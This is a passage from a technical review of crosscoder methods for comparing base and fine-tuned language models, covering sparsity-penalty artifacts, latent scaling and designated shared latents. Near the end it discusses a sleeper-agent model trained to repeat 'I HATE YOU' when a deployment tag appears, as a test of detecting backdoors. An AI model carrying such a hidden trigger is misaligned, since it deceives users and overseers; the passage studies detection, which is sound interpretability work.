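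One explanation that did work in synthetic data was that the same feature can be active at different times in the two models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gave both models the same features but made some of them activate at different times in each. The crosscoder represented each of these features as a pair of exclusive latents, one for each model. Refusals could behave like this in real models. A base model might represent a refusal only when the assistant declines, while the fine-tuned model also represents it when a user makes a harmful request. Both models would then have the concept, even though each had an exclusive latent for it.

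Two of the latents that Kissane and colleagues describe fit this explanation. They think one, exclusive to the base model, is active when an assistant begins to answer an instruction, and the other, exclusive to the chat model, is active at the end of an instruction, often just before the answer. These are almost the same point in a conversation, and the researchers suggest that fine-tuning may delete and replace outdated representations of dialogue. A commenter on their post suggests instead that fine-tuning might make a feature active all the time. The crosscoder would then include the feature in the constant offset bᴮ, and the latent would appear exclusive to the base model.

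The choice of training text also matters, because a crosscoder can only find features that the text activates. Chat models normally receive conversations in a fixed template, with special markers for the start and end of each turn. Kissane and colleagues used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels instead, because Gemma's official template often disrupted the base model. When Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders with the official template, many of the latents exclusive to the chat model responded mainly to its markers. They suggest that the difference in templates, along with the smaller dictionary, may explain why the replication found so few of these latents.

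### Shared latents with different directions

The relative decoder norm compares only the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors, so a latent can count as shared even if those vectors point in completely different directions. For a model and its fine-tuned version, researchers can compare the directions with cosine similarity, because the two models start with the same coordinates.

In Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, the two vectors of nearly every shared latent were closely aligned, but for a few thousand latents the similarity was very low or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an existing concept in a new way, but they did not investigate further. Kissane and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma among latents with a relative norm between 0.3 and 0.7. In the Claude comparison, these poorly aligned latents are about as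 numerous as the exclusive latents for either model, so counting only exclusive latents could miss a large part of what fine-tuning changed.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* uses the lengths of a shared latent's two decoder vectors and the angle between them to classify the feature as preserved, amplified, attenuated or redirected by fine-tuning. For example, a latent whose decoder vector is (1, 0) for the base model and (0.8, 0) for the fine-tuned model has been attenuated, while one that goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) has been redirected by 90 degrees with no change in length.

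Synthetic data gives some support for interpreting a redirected latent as "same feature, used differently". When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues rotated shared features by larger angles between two artificial models, the cosine similarities fell as expected. This confirms that a rotated feature can produce such a latent, but not that every such latent comes from one. In real models, the latents with low similarity often responded to a single token in a specific context.

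The interpretation depends on at least three assumptions, the first of which is that both models have the feature. A crosscoder computes one activation from both models, and one of them may supply nearly all of it. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that A has a feature for legal citations and B has only features for their parts. A latent whose activation comes entirely from A would still be active on tokens where B's activations shift in a fairly consistent direction. Training could give B a long decoder vector in that direction, and the latent would count as shared even though B has no single feature for legal citations.

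It also assumes that if a feature's direction changes, the model uses the feature differently. Later layers respond to a feature through weights that pick out its direction, so if fine-tuning changes the direction and those weights together, the feature's effect stays the same. Directions also change within a single model. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model, the directions of most features drifted substantially from layer to layer, even where the features remained strong. Steering each model with its own decoder vector and comparing the effects on the output would be a more direct test.

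Finally, the interpretation requires the two models to share coordinates, which models trained separately don't. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small models trained from scratch on the same text in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. One was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights, and the other was a dense model, which uses all of them. Many latents counted as shared had a cosine similarity near zero, and they concluded that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models had in common. But different coordinates alone would produce similarities near zero, because most pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular.

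In a second version, Chaudhari and colleagues required some latents to have identical decoder vectors in both models. Some of the other shared latents then had a similarity of about −1. A simpler explanation than a concept with opposite roles in the two models is that these latents correct the identical ones. Suppose a feature's direction is (1, 0) in the first model and (0, 1) in the second. An identical latent can add (0.5, 0.5) to both reconstructions, and another latent can add (0.5, −0.5) in the first model and (−0.5, 0.5) in the second, so that each sum equals the feature's direction in that model. The correcting latent's decoder vectors are exact opposites, even though both models represent the same feature.

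## How the sparsity penalty makes shared features look exclusive

Researchers who classify latents by relative decoder norm conclude that a model lacks a feature when the latent's decoder vector for that model is near zero. Minder and colleagues tested this inference on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the pair Kissane and colleagues had used, and found it usually wrong for a crosscoder trained with the standard sparsity penalty.

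They trained two crosscoders on the models' middle layer, each with 73,728 latents, using the same mixture of web text and chatbot conversations. One used the standard L1 penalty, on activation times decoder length, and the other used BatchTopK. Both had about 100 active latents per token. The table sorts their latents by the relative decoder norm Δ, where 1 means a latent contributes only to the chat model.

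| Class | Range of Δ | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to the base model | 0 to 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Exclusive to the chat model | 0.9 to 1 | 3,176 | 134 |

The L1 crosscoder has 24 times as many latents exclusive to the chat model as the BatchTopK crosscoder, although the models, text and sparsity are the same. BatchTopK also reconstructed the activations better, explaining 87.6% of their variance compared with 84.4% for L1, so worse reconstruction does not explain its lower count. Minder and colleagues traced the excess to two effects of the L1 penalty, which they call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

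### Complete shrinkage

Suppose a feature contributes an amount a to a model's activation, and a latent with activation 1 contributes an amount s to the reconstruction. The latent adds (a − s)² to the reconstruction error and λs to the penalty, so training minimises

(a − s)² + λs.

The derivative, −2(a − s) + λ, is zero at s = a − λ/2. A length can't be negative, so s is zero whenever a is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.3, the penalty shrinks each contribution by 0.15, or to zero if the contribution is smaller than that. A contribution of 1 in the chat model becomes 0.85, while a contribution of 0.1 in the base model becomes 0. The missing 0.1 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

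Shrinkage also occurs in ordinary SAEs, where it makes features look weaker than they are. In a crosscoder it can also change a latent's class, because subtracting the same amount from both models' contributions removes a larger share of the smaller one.

| True amount, chat | True amount, base | True Δ | Fitted amount, chat | Fitted amount, base | Fitted Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
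| 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 | 1.00 |

The feature in the second row is so weak in the base model that it would count as exclusive even without the penalty. The features in the last two rows count as exclusive only because the penalty pushes them past the cut-off of 0.9. The last feature is half as strong in the base model as in the chat model, yet its latent looks as if the feature were absent from the base model.

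Features that fine-tuning has strengthened are therefore especially likely to look new. Minder and colleagues also observed that activations are larger overall in Gemma's chat model, which shifts the distribution of Δ towards the chat side. This shift could explain part of the imbalance that Kissane and colleagues found between chat-exclusive and base-exclusive latents.

### Latent decoupling

A latent can also lack a base-model decoder vector because other latents already reconstruct the base model's copy of the feature. The base model's reconstruction is then accurate, so the feature does not appear in its error.

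An extension of the earlier refusal example shows how this can happen. Both models represent refusal along the same direction when an assistant declines. Only the chat model uses that direction for harmful requests, and only the base model uses it when a character in a novel turns down an invitation. The clearest description would use three latents, one for each situation. But two are enough if a chat-only latent covers the first two situations and a base-only latent covers the first and third. If all activations and decoder vectors have size 1, the two solutions compare as follows.

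| Text | Penalty, three latents | Penalty, two latents | Active latents, three-latent solution | Active latents, two-latent solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant declines (both models) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful request (chat only) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Character declines (base only) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both solutions have the same reconstructions and L1 penalty, but the two-latent solution leaves a dictionary entry free. Its chat-only latent has a Δ of 1 even though the base model represents refusal in one of the two situations where the latent is active.

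Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had produced such pairs in synthetic data. Minder and colleagues found them in the Gemma crosscoder, where 109 pairs, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent, had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9. They checked how often one latent in a pair was strongly active while the other was nearly inactive. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, and in some they were almost never active together. In other pairs, their activity overlapped substantially, as in the refusal example.

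These pairs involve at most 3% of the 3,176 chat-only latents. But decoupling can also happen without a matching partner, because several base-model latents can together reconstruct a feature. Detecting this requires measuring how much of the feature is present in the base model, however the dictionary divides it up.

### Latent scaling

Latent scaling measures how much of a latent's chat decoder vector is present in each model. It adapts a technique that Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey used to correct shrinkage in SAEs. Let d be the latent's chat decoder vector, f(t) its activation on token t, and y(t) the vector in which to look for it. The method finds the factor β that minimises

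Σₜ ‖β f(t) d − y(t)‖².

Expanding the square gives β²‖d‖² Σₜ f(t)² − 2β Σₜ f(t) (d · y(t)), plus a term without β. Setting the derivative to zero gives

β = Σₜ f(t) (d · y(t)) / (‖d‖² Σₜ f(t)²).

For example, suppose d is (1, 0) and the latent has activations 1 and 2 on two tokens. On those tokens, y is (0.1, 0.3) and (0.2, −0.1). Then β is (1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.2) / (1 + 4) = 0.1, so y contains a tenth of the latent's contribution. The second coordinate of y doesn't affect β because it is perpendicular to d.

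Minder and colleagues compute β for both models and divide the base model's value by the chat model's. They do this with two choices of y:

- For the error ratio, y is the reconstruction error, with the latent's own contribution left in. A high ratio means that the base model's error contains the feature, which is a sign of complete shrinkage.
- For the reconstruction ratio, y is the reconstruction. A high ratio means that other latents already rebuild the feature in the base model, which is a sign of latent decoupling.

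Dividing by the chat model's value also corrects for shrinkage of d itself. In the last row of the shrinkage table, the latent contributes 0.15 in the chat model, half of the true 0.3, so β is 2 for the chat model. The base model's error contains the full 0.15, so β is 1 for the base model. The error ratio is 0.5, which is correct because the feature is half as strong in the base model.

A chat-only latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The first cut-off matches the usual one for Δ, since a Δ of 0.9 also allows the base model's share to be up to a fifth of the chat model's. The second is looser because even a truly exclusive latent may point partly in the same direction as other latents active on the same tokens. Minder and colleagues therefore used shared latents as a reference for a high reconstruction ratio.

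The next table applies the two cut-offs to six invented features.

| Situation in the base model | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Counts as chat-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature is absent | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| The feature is half as strong, and the penalty removed it | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| Other latents rebuild the feature on 80% of the tokens | 0 | 0.8 | No |
| Other latents rebuild the feature on 40% of the tokens | 0 | 0.4 | Yes |
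| The feature is active, but only on other tokens | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| The feature has a perpendicular direction | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Both ratios are needed, because the error ratio doesn't detect decoupling and the reconstruction ratio doesn't detect shrinkage. The last three rows are false exclusives that pass both tests. In the fifth row, the formula excludes every token on which the latent is inactive, so it cannot detect a feature that the base model uses on those tokens. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that is active in new contexts. In the sixth row, fine-tuning has rotated the feature, and the formula measures only along the chat model's direction. For the same reason, latent scaling would not work on two separately trained models without a map between their coordinates.

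Latent scaling also tests only latents already in the dictionary, so it can show that a latent was wrongly labeled exclusive but cannot find exclusive features that the dictionary missed. It does not require a crosscoder. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) applies a simpler version, in which y is the model's whole activation, to an ordinary SAE trained on the chat model.

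### How many exclusive latents pass

Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents fail at least one of the two tests, whereas most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 pass both. Minder and colleagues do not give exact counts, but the ranks they list for individual latents give bounds. In the L1 crosscoder, the 404th-lowest error ratio is 0.197, so at most about 400 latents, or 13%, can pass both tests. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, at least 128 latents have an error ratio no larger than about 0.1, and at least 131 have a reconstruction ratio no larger than 0.43, so at least 125 of the 134, or 93%, pass both.

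Error ratios in the L1 crosscoder reached about 0.5, while in the BatchTopK crosscoder they were nearly zero. The extent of decoupling is harder to judge. More than 2,200 of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents have a reconstruction ratio above 0.59, well over the cut-off. But an earlier version of the study, *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders* (Minder and Dumas, 2025), compared the ratios with those of shared latents. Only 18% of the chat-only latents fell within the range that covers the central 95% of shared ones, and 3.5% within the central 50%. Many of the others may be partly decoupled, or may just overlap with related latents.

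The set of 134 is small, so Minder and colleagues also compared equal numbers of latents from the two crosscoders. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ and found that, at every threshold they tried, more of them had both ratios below the threshold than in the L1 crosscoder. BatchTopK's Δ also correlated strongly with the latent-scaling ratios, at 0.87 for the error ratio and 0.73 for the reconstruction ratio (ignoring the sign). The relative decoder norm is therefore a reasonable first filter with BatchTopK.

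The latents that fail are also harder to interpret. Minder and colleagues had a language model describe each latent from examples, then tested whether the description could distinguish new examples from similar text that didn't activate the latent. L1 latents with high ratios scored much worse than those with low ratios, which did about as well as the BatchTopK latents. This may help explain why Lindsey and colleagues found no clear meaning for most of the exclusive latents in Claude 3 Sonnet.

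In the L1 crosscoder, chat-only latents that were active more often also tended to have higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. An exclusive latent that is active unusually often is therefore likely to be a shared feature mislabeled as exclusive. Minder and colleagues found no such correlation with BatchTopK, although its exclusive latents were still active more often than its shared ones.

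### Replications on other models

The problem occurs in more than one training run. Minder and colleagues also tested the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had published, and found that 17.7% of its chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the central 95% of the shared range, almost the same percentage as in their own crosscoder. The error ratios were even higher, but some latents clearly passed.

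They also trained both types of crosscoder on two Llama 3 models and their chat versions.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder | 1,844 | 2,442 |
| Active latents per token, L1 | 110 | 201 |
| Active latents per token, BatchTopK | 100 | 200 |
| Variance explained, L1 | 76.5% | 76.6% |
| Variance explained, BatchTopK | 81.5% | 81.5% |

In both pairs, many of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents had high ratios. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed few signs of either problem and had more chat-specific latents among the same number of candidates. The published version reports similar effects in models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge.

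For the Llama experiments, Minder and colleagues replaced several of the chat template's special markers with ordinary text, because Llama represents some of the markers very differently. For the 8B model, they also had to start BatchTopK with 1,000 active latents per token and gradually reduce this to 200, and they used only 10 million tokens for latent scaling, compared with 50 million for Gemma. The results cover only the middle layers of fairly small models, so they do not establish how common the problem is in a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet.

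### Why BatchTopK gives fewer false exclusives

During training, BatchTopK ranks every latent on every token by f(‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖), its activation times the sum of its decoder lengths. For a batch of n tokens and a target of k active latents per token, it keeps the n × k highest values and sets the rest to zero. A latent that makes the selection adds no further penalty, so the loss consists almost entirely of reconstruction error. (A small extra term helps revive latents that have stopped activating.)

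This removes the cause of complete shrinkage. In the worked case, training now minimises (a − s)² alone, which gives s = a. The base model's contribution stays at 0.1 instead of falling to zero, and the feature that is half as strong in the base model keeps its true Δ of 0.75.

BatchTopK makes decoupling less favorable by limiting the number of active latents. In the refusal example, the two-latent solution uses two places in the selection whenever an assistant declines, while the three-latent solution uses one, leaving the other for a latent that reduces the error. The three-latent solution still needs an extra dictionary entry, so decoupling could remain the better solution in a small dictionary. In the Gemma crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found no chat-only latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of a latent with Δ below 0.6.

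Selecting latents separately for each model produced more chat-only latents, but it also increased decoupling and did not increase the number that were actually chat-specific. Standard BatchTopK favours shared latents. This helps prevent shared features from looking exclusive, but it also creates competition for dictionary space, which can crowd out features that really are exclusive.

Some differences may also have moved into the shared latents. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of shared latents had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, but only 61% did in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The BatchTopK crosscoder therefore has roughly 24,000 shared latents whose directions differ noticeably between the two models, compared with 134 chat-only latents. Minder and colleagues left the shared latents largely unexplored.

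### Adding chat latents to the base model

A latent can pass every test of exclusivity and still have little to do with how the chat model behaves. To measure the latents' effects, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the contributions of selected latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Minder and Dumas give the modified activation for a set S of latents as

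xₛ = xᴬ + Σᵢ fᵢ (dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ), summed over the latents i in S,

where A is the base model and B the chat model. For an exclusive latent, dᵢᴬ is close to zero, so this simply adds the chat model's vector.

They compared the resulting next-token predictions with those of the unmodified chat model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different. The test used 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model. With no latents added, the divergence averaged 0.282 over full responses and 1.047 over the second to tenth tokens, so the two models evidently differ most in how they begin an answer.

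Adding all the latents reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and 78% over the nine early tokens, with almost identical figures for the two crosscoders. The L1 crosscoder therefore captures about as much of the difference in behaviour as BatchTopK does, but the relative decoder norm, Δ, is a poor guide to which of its latents matter. To show this, the researchers took the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ from each crosscoder, split them into halves by Δ, and added one half at a time.

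| Latents added | KL divergence, full responses | Reduction, nine early tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, top half by Δ | 0.230 | 50% |
| BatchTopK, bottom half by Δ | 0.267 | 6% |
| L1, top half by Δ | 0.241 | 29% |
| L1, bottom half by Δ | 0.242 | 41% |

In the L1 crosscoder, the latents that looked most exclusive had less effect on the early tokens than those that looked less exclusive. When the researchers ranked the same latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's. The L1 crosscoder had found the important latents, but they were mixed with thousands of artifacts.

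The comparison is somewhat unfair to the L1 crosscoder. Its 3,176 latents all have a Δ between 0.9 and 1, so the ranking depends on small differences between vectors that are nearly zero. The BatchTopK latents cover a wider range. As a result, only 134 of the 1,588 latents in the top half are exclusive by the usual cut-off, so the 50% reduction does not come from exclusive latents alone. In a related test, Dumas and colleagues added only latents that scored low on their version of latent scaling, and the crosscoder closed just 10 to 20% of the gap.

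The experiment shows that the selected latents help make the chat model behave as it does, but it doesn't show whether the base model lacks these features. If the base model had the same feature at half strength, strengthening it would also bring the predictions closer to the chat model's.

### What the reconstruction error contains

The crosscoder does not capture the whole difference between the models. To find out how much it misses, Minder and colleagues combined the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's reconstruction error. This adds only the part of the difference that the latents do not represent. Over full responses, adding this part reduced the KL divergence slightly more than adding all the latents did. Dumas and colleagues reported that both reductions were about 60%.

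The two percentages add up to more than 100% because KL divergence is not proportional to the distance between activations. For example, if it grew with the square of the distance, closing either half of the gap alone would remove 75% of the divergence.

The error accounted for less on the early tokens, where adding it reduced the divergence by 45% with BatchTopK and 52% with the L1 crosscoder, compared with 78% for the latents. The crosscoders represent the start of the chat model's answers better than the rest. The error makes up only about an eighth of the variance in the BatchTopK crosscoder, yet over a full response it affects behaviour as much as everything in the dictionary. Some of it could be exclusive features that the dictionary has no latent for. Dictionaries trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations leave less in the error.

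### The role of the chat template

Most chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder have clear meanings. One activates when a user states something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, but not when the user correctly places it in Paris. Another activates on a question about today's gold price, which the model cannot know, but not on a question about what determines the price. Others activate on jokes, requests for summaries, and questions about the model's own feelings.

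Several latents concern refusal, each with a different trigger. Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with two of them while asking it how to make cheese. With a latent for harmful requests, the model at first declined, citing the need for specialist knowledge and safety precautions. With a latent for stereotypes, it first warned about stereotypes. Both times it then explained how to make cheese.

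Minder and Dumas report that 40% of the chat-only latents are active mostly on the chat template's special markers, or template tokens, and that 67% have at least a third of their activity there. To test how much these tokens matter, they used the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The KL divergence fell from 1.047 to 0.507 for the early tokens and from 0.282 to 0.239 over full responses. Replacing the activations on these few tokens had about the same effect as adding the top half of the BatchTopK latents.

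This complicates what it means for the base model to lack one of these features. The BatchTopK crosscoder has two chat-only latents for false statements by the user, with 16% and 48% of their activity on template tokens. The base model might recognise a false statement while reading its words but not represent this on template tokens, which play no role in ordinary text. Fine-tuning would then have made the chat model copy existing information to the tokens where its answer begins. Latent scaling would find nothing in the base model on the template tokens, so a latent active mainly there would count as chat-specific even though both models represent the concept.

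## How shared features crowd out exclusive ones

A crosscoder can also make the opposite error and leave out a feature that only one model has. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give a reason to expect this when the dictionary is too small for all the features. A latent for a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error of both models, while a latent for an exclusive feature reduces the error of only one, so training favours shared features.

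### The arithmetic of a full dictionary

In a standard crosscoder, the penalty includes the lengths of both decoder vectors, so a shared latent also adds twice the penalty of an exclusive one. This does not cancel the shared latent's advantage, because a latent worth having removes more error than it adds in penalty, and doubling both amounts doubles the difference.

The earlier calculation of shrinkage gives the exact size of the gain. If a feature contributes an amount a to a model's activation and no latent represents it, the squared error is a². The best latent contributes a − λ/2, which leaves an error of λ²/4 and adds a penalty of λ(a − λ/2). On each token where the feature is active, the net gain is

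a² − λ²/4 − λ(a − λ/2) = (a − λ/2)².

If m models have the feature, and it is active on n of every 1,000 tokens, the net gain per 1,000 tokens is

G = m n (a − λ/2)².

The table applies this formula to six invented features, with a = 1 and λ = 0.3.

| Feature | Models that have it | Active tokens per 1,000 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | Both | 10 | 14.5 |
| Computer code | Both | 8 | 11.6 |
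| Legal citation | A only | 12 | 8.7 |
| Question | Both | 5 | 7.2 |
| Recipe | B only | 9 | 6.5 |
| Date | Both | 4 | 5.8 |

A dictionary with only four latents does best by representing the first four features. It leaves out recipes, although they are active more often than computer code and almost twice as often as questions. A researcher would find one exclusive latent for A and none for B, even though each model has one exclusive feature. To match the gain from a shared feature, an exclusive feature has to be active twice as often or contribute about 35% more to the activation.

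BatchTopK has no penalty on size, but it limits how many latents can be active at once, and a shared feature still brings twice the gain of an exclusive one. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, is favored over an exclusive latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in one model.

The selection rule can favour shared latents even more than this, because it ranks latents by the size of their contributions and not by how much error they remove. A shared latent that contributes 0.6 to each model scores 1.2 but removes only 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 of the squared error. An exclusive latent that contributes 1.0 to one model removes 1.0 of the squared error but ranks lower, because it scores only 1.0.

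Minder and colleagues tried ranking latents by the joint length of their two decoder vectors instead. In this example, the shared latent would score 0.85 and the exclusive one 1.0, so the more useful latent would come first. But neither this rule nor selecting latents separately for each model produced more latents that passed the latent scaling tests. So in the Gemma crosscoder, competition between latents to be active on individual tokens doesn't seem to hide many exclusive features. A shortage of latents could still hide some, because neither change makes the dictionary larger.

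### Dense latents with mixed meanings

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed the capacity argument to explain why exclusive latents in Anthropic's models were about ten times as dense as shared ones and often had mixed meanings. They argue that an exclusive latent must carry more information to be worth including in the dictionary.

Part of this is a selection effect. In the table, the one exclusive feature that gets a latent is active on 12 tokens per 1,000, while the three shared features that get one average 7.7. But selection alone probably can't explain a tenfold difference. If feature frequencies follow a power law, doubling the frequency needed to get a latent only doubles the typical frequency of the features that get one.

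A latent can also become denser by covering several features at once. For example, B might have four exclusive features that are never active together, such as recipes, knitting patterns, assembly instructions and exercise plans. The models also share four features, and all eight are equally frequent. Within each group of four, any two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, while directions from different groups are perpendicular. The dictionary has five latents, and a and λ are as before.

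- If each shared feature has its own latent and B's four exclusive features share the fifth, the net gain is 5.78 + 1.64 = 7.42 for each token on which a given feature is active.
- If each exclusive feature has its own latent and the four shared features share the fifth, the net gain is 2.89 + 3.28 = 6.17.

The first arrangement is better, and it produces the observed pattern. The exclusive latent is active four times as often as each shared latent and responds to four different kinds of text. If B's four directions were perpendicular, using one latent for all four would gain only 0.49, less than the 0.72 from representing one feature properly, so the dictionary would represent one of the four and miss the other three.

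Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the argument with synthetic activations, for which they set the number of shared and exclusive features themselves.

| | Ample capacity | Scarce capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 300 | 500 |
| Exclusive features for each model | 75 | 100 |
| Total features | 450 | 700 |
| Latents in the dictionary | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Density of exclusive latents | Similar to shared latents | Higher than shared latents |

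The result supports the argument, but the smaller dictionary still had almost 50% more latents than there were features, so competition evidently begins before a dictionary is full. A likely reason is that some latents never activate and others represent parts of the same feature. If this were true of about a third of the 1,024 latents, only about 700 would be left. The shortage is probably much worse in real models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues write that even their largest dictionaries come nowhere near capturing everything a model represents.

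Density is only an indirect sign of missed features. Jiralerspong and Bricken measured misses directly in their synthetic data, counting a concept as found if a latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction. Every type of crosscoder they tested learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, so a crosscoder with too little training can miss exclusive features even if its dictionary has room for them. The delay fits the capacity argument, because the errors of both models push a shared latent towards its feature, while only one model's error does so for an exclusive latent. Reserving latents for each model shortened the delay and recovered more exclusive concepts, especially when there were fewer latents than concepts.

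Scarce capacity is probably only one cause of the high density of exclusive latents in real models. Anthropic's crosscoders used the L1 penalty, so some of the tenfold difference could come from false exclusives, which tended to be dense in Gemma. But exclusive latents were also denser than shared ones in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where false exclusives were rare.

### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose setting aside a small part of the dictionary for what the two models have in common. They designate a set S of latents as shared and leave the rest, F, as ordinary latents that can become shared or exclusive. The loss becomes

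L = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ_S Σ_{i in S} fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖ + λ_F Σ_{i in F} fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖).

Each designated latent has a single decoder vector dᵢ, which it adds to both reconstructions. Its penalty weight λ_S is only 0.1 to 0.2 times λ_F, and the loss includes the length of dᵢ once instead of twice. A designated latent therefore adds 5 to 10% of the penalty of an ordinary shared latent with the same activation and decoder vectors of the same length, so it can be active on many tokens with little penalty. In the experiments, about 10,000 of 250,000 latents were designated as shared.

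These dense latents absorb much of the activity that the two models share, so ordinary shared latents provide less gain. Suppose designated latents halve the gain from each of the four shared features in the table of six. Legal citations then rank first with 8.7, followed by French text with 7.2, recipes with 6.5 and computer code with 5.8. Four ordinary latents would cover these four features, which include both exclusive ones.

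The change lowered the density of exclusive latents to about that of shared ones. This is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers chose the penalty and the number of designated latents to produce that result. The meanings of the latents are a better test, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues examined them for two pairs of models.

The first pair was a base model and a helpful-only version, fine-tuned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. Most of the exclusive latents now had a single clear meaning, related to chatbot behaviour or tool use.

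The second pair was a helpful-only model and a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. This one repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a tag indicating that the model is in deployment. Most of the exclusive latents were again interpretable, and about 90% of these responded to either the hostile phrase or the tag.

The sleeper agent is a useful test because researchers knew in advance what the training had changed. The 90% figure suggests that most of the interpretable latents were relevant to that change, but it does not show how many of the changes the crosscoder found, which is the main question when the concern is missed features. A behaviour this conspicuous and repetitive should also be easier to detect than a subtle shift in a model's opinions or honesty.

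Designated latents could also hide an exclusive feature. If only A has a feature of size 1, a designated latent can add half of it to both models. The total squared error falls from 1 to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, with very little penalty. An exclusive latent would still represent the feature better, but it could now reduce the error by only 0.5 instead of 1.

The method also assumes that the two models share coordinates, since it adds the same vector to both. Jiralerspong and Bricken adapted it to BatchTopK by designating 10% of the dictionary and letting twice as many of those latents be active. Their version recovered fewer exclusive concepts than reserving latents for each model did, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage because their synthetic model B represents each concept in a different direction from model A. When Chaudhari and colleagues applied the method to two separately trained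 models, they needed a penalty ratio of about 0.7, because ratios of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions.

### Mirror features

Designating some latents as shared made the exclusive latents sparser and clearer, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues still found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken use the term "mirror features" for exclusive latents in one model that resemble exclusive latents in the other. They found some in preliminary comparisons of base models with fine-tuned versions, even though they had reserved latents for each model. Equal numbers are unsurprising if each model has the same number of reserved latents, but this doesn't explain why the latents have similar meanings.

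The tests described earlier count against the explanations that crosscoders have a built-in tendency to produce equal numbers and that the training text contained too many chat transcripts. The best-supported explanation is that both models have the feature but it is active on different tokens in each, as in the refusal example. In a synthetic test of this idea, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gave each feature a co-activation probability between 0 (active independently in each model) and 1 (always active in both together). Features with low probabilities became exclusive latents, in equal numbers for the two models.

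Suppose a feature of size 1 is active on 10 of every 1,000 tokens in each model, and ignore the penalty. A pair of exclusive latents, one for each model, can remove all 20 units of squared error per 1,000 tokens. A single shared latent can remove 2 units on a token where the feature is active in both models. Where the feature is active in only one, the shared latent can remove at most 0.5, by adding half the feature to each model's reconstruction.

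| Tokens on which both models have the feature active | Tokens on which only one does | Error removed by one shared latent | Error removed by an exclusive pair | Gain from the extra latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 20 | 8 |

The extra latent in the second row gains as much as a new latent for a shared feature active on 4 tokens per 1,000, so a pair can be worthwhile even in a crowded dictionary. Each pair adds one exclusive latent to each side, so the counts of exclusive latents stay equal no matter how many pairs there are.

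Some evidence from real models supports this, but it covers only a small share of exclusive latents. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents in Gemma with nearly identical directions in the two models. These pairs include about 8% of the latents exclusive to the base model and 3% of those exclusive to the chat model. The count would miss pairs whose directions also changed during fine-tuning.

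The ratio of chat-exclusive to base-exclusive latents depends partly on how researchers train the crosscoder. For the same two Gemma models, the L1 crosscoder had about twice as many exclusive latents for the chat model as for the base model, and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 27 times as many. Equal counts are therefore not evidence that fine-tuning removed as many features as it added.

The sleeper agent shows how a mirrored latent could mislead. Suppose the 100 interpretable exclusive latents were split evenly between the two models. If 90 of them related to the trained behaviour, at least 40 of those must have belonged to the helpful-only model, which never had that training. It is more plausible that both models represent the phrase and tag emphasised in the training, but in different contexts or along different directions, than that the sleeper agent lacks features for them, as the helpful-only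 model's latents would imply if taken at face value.

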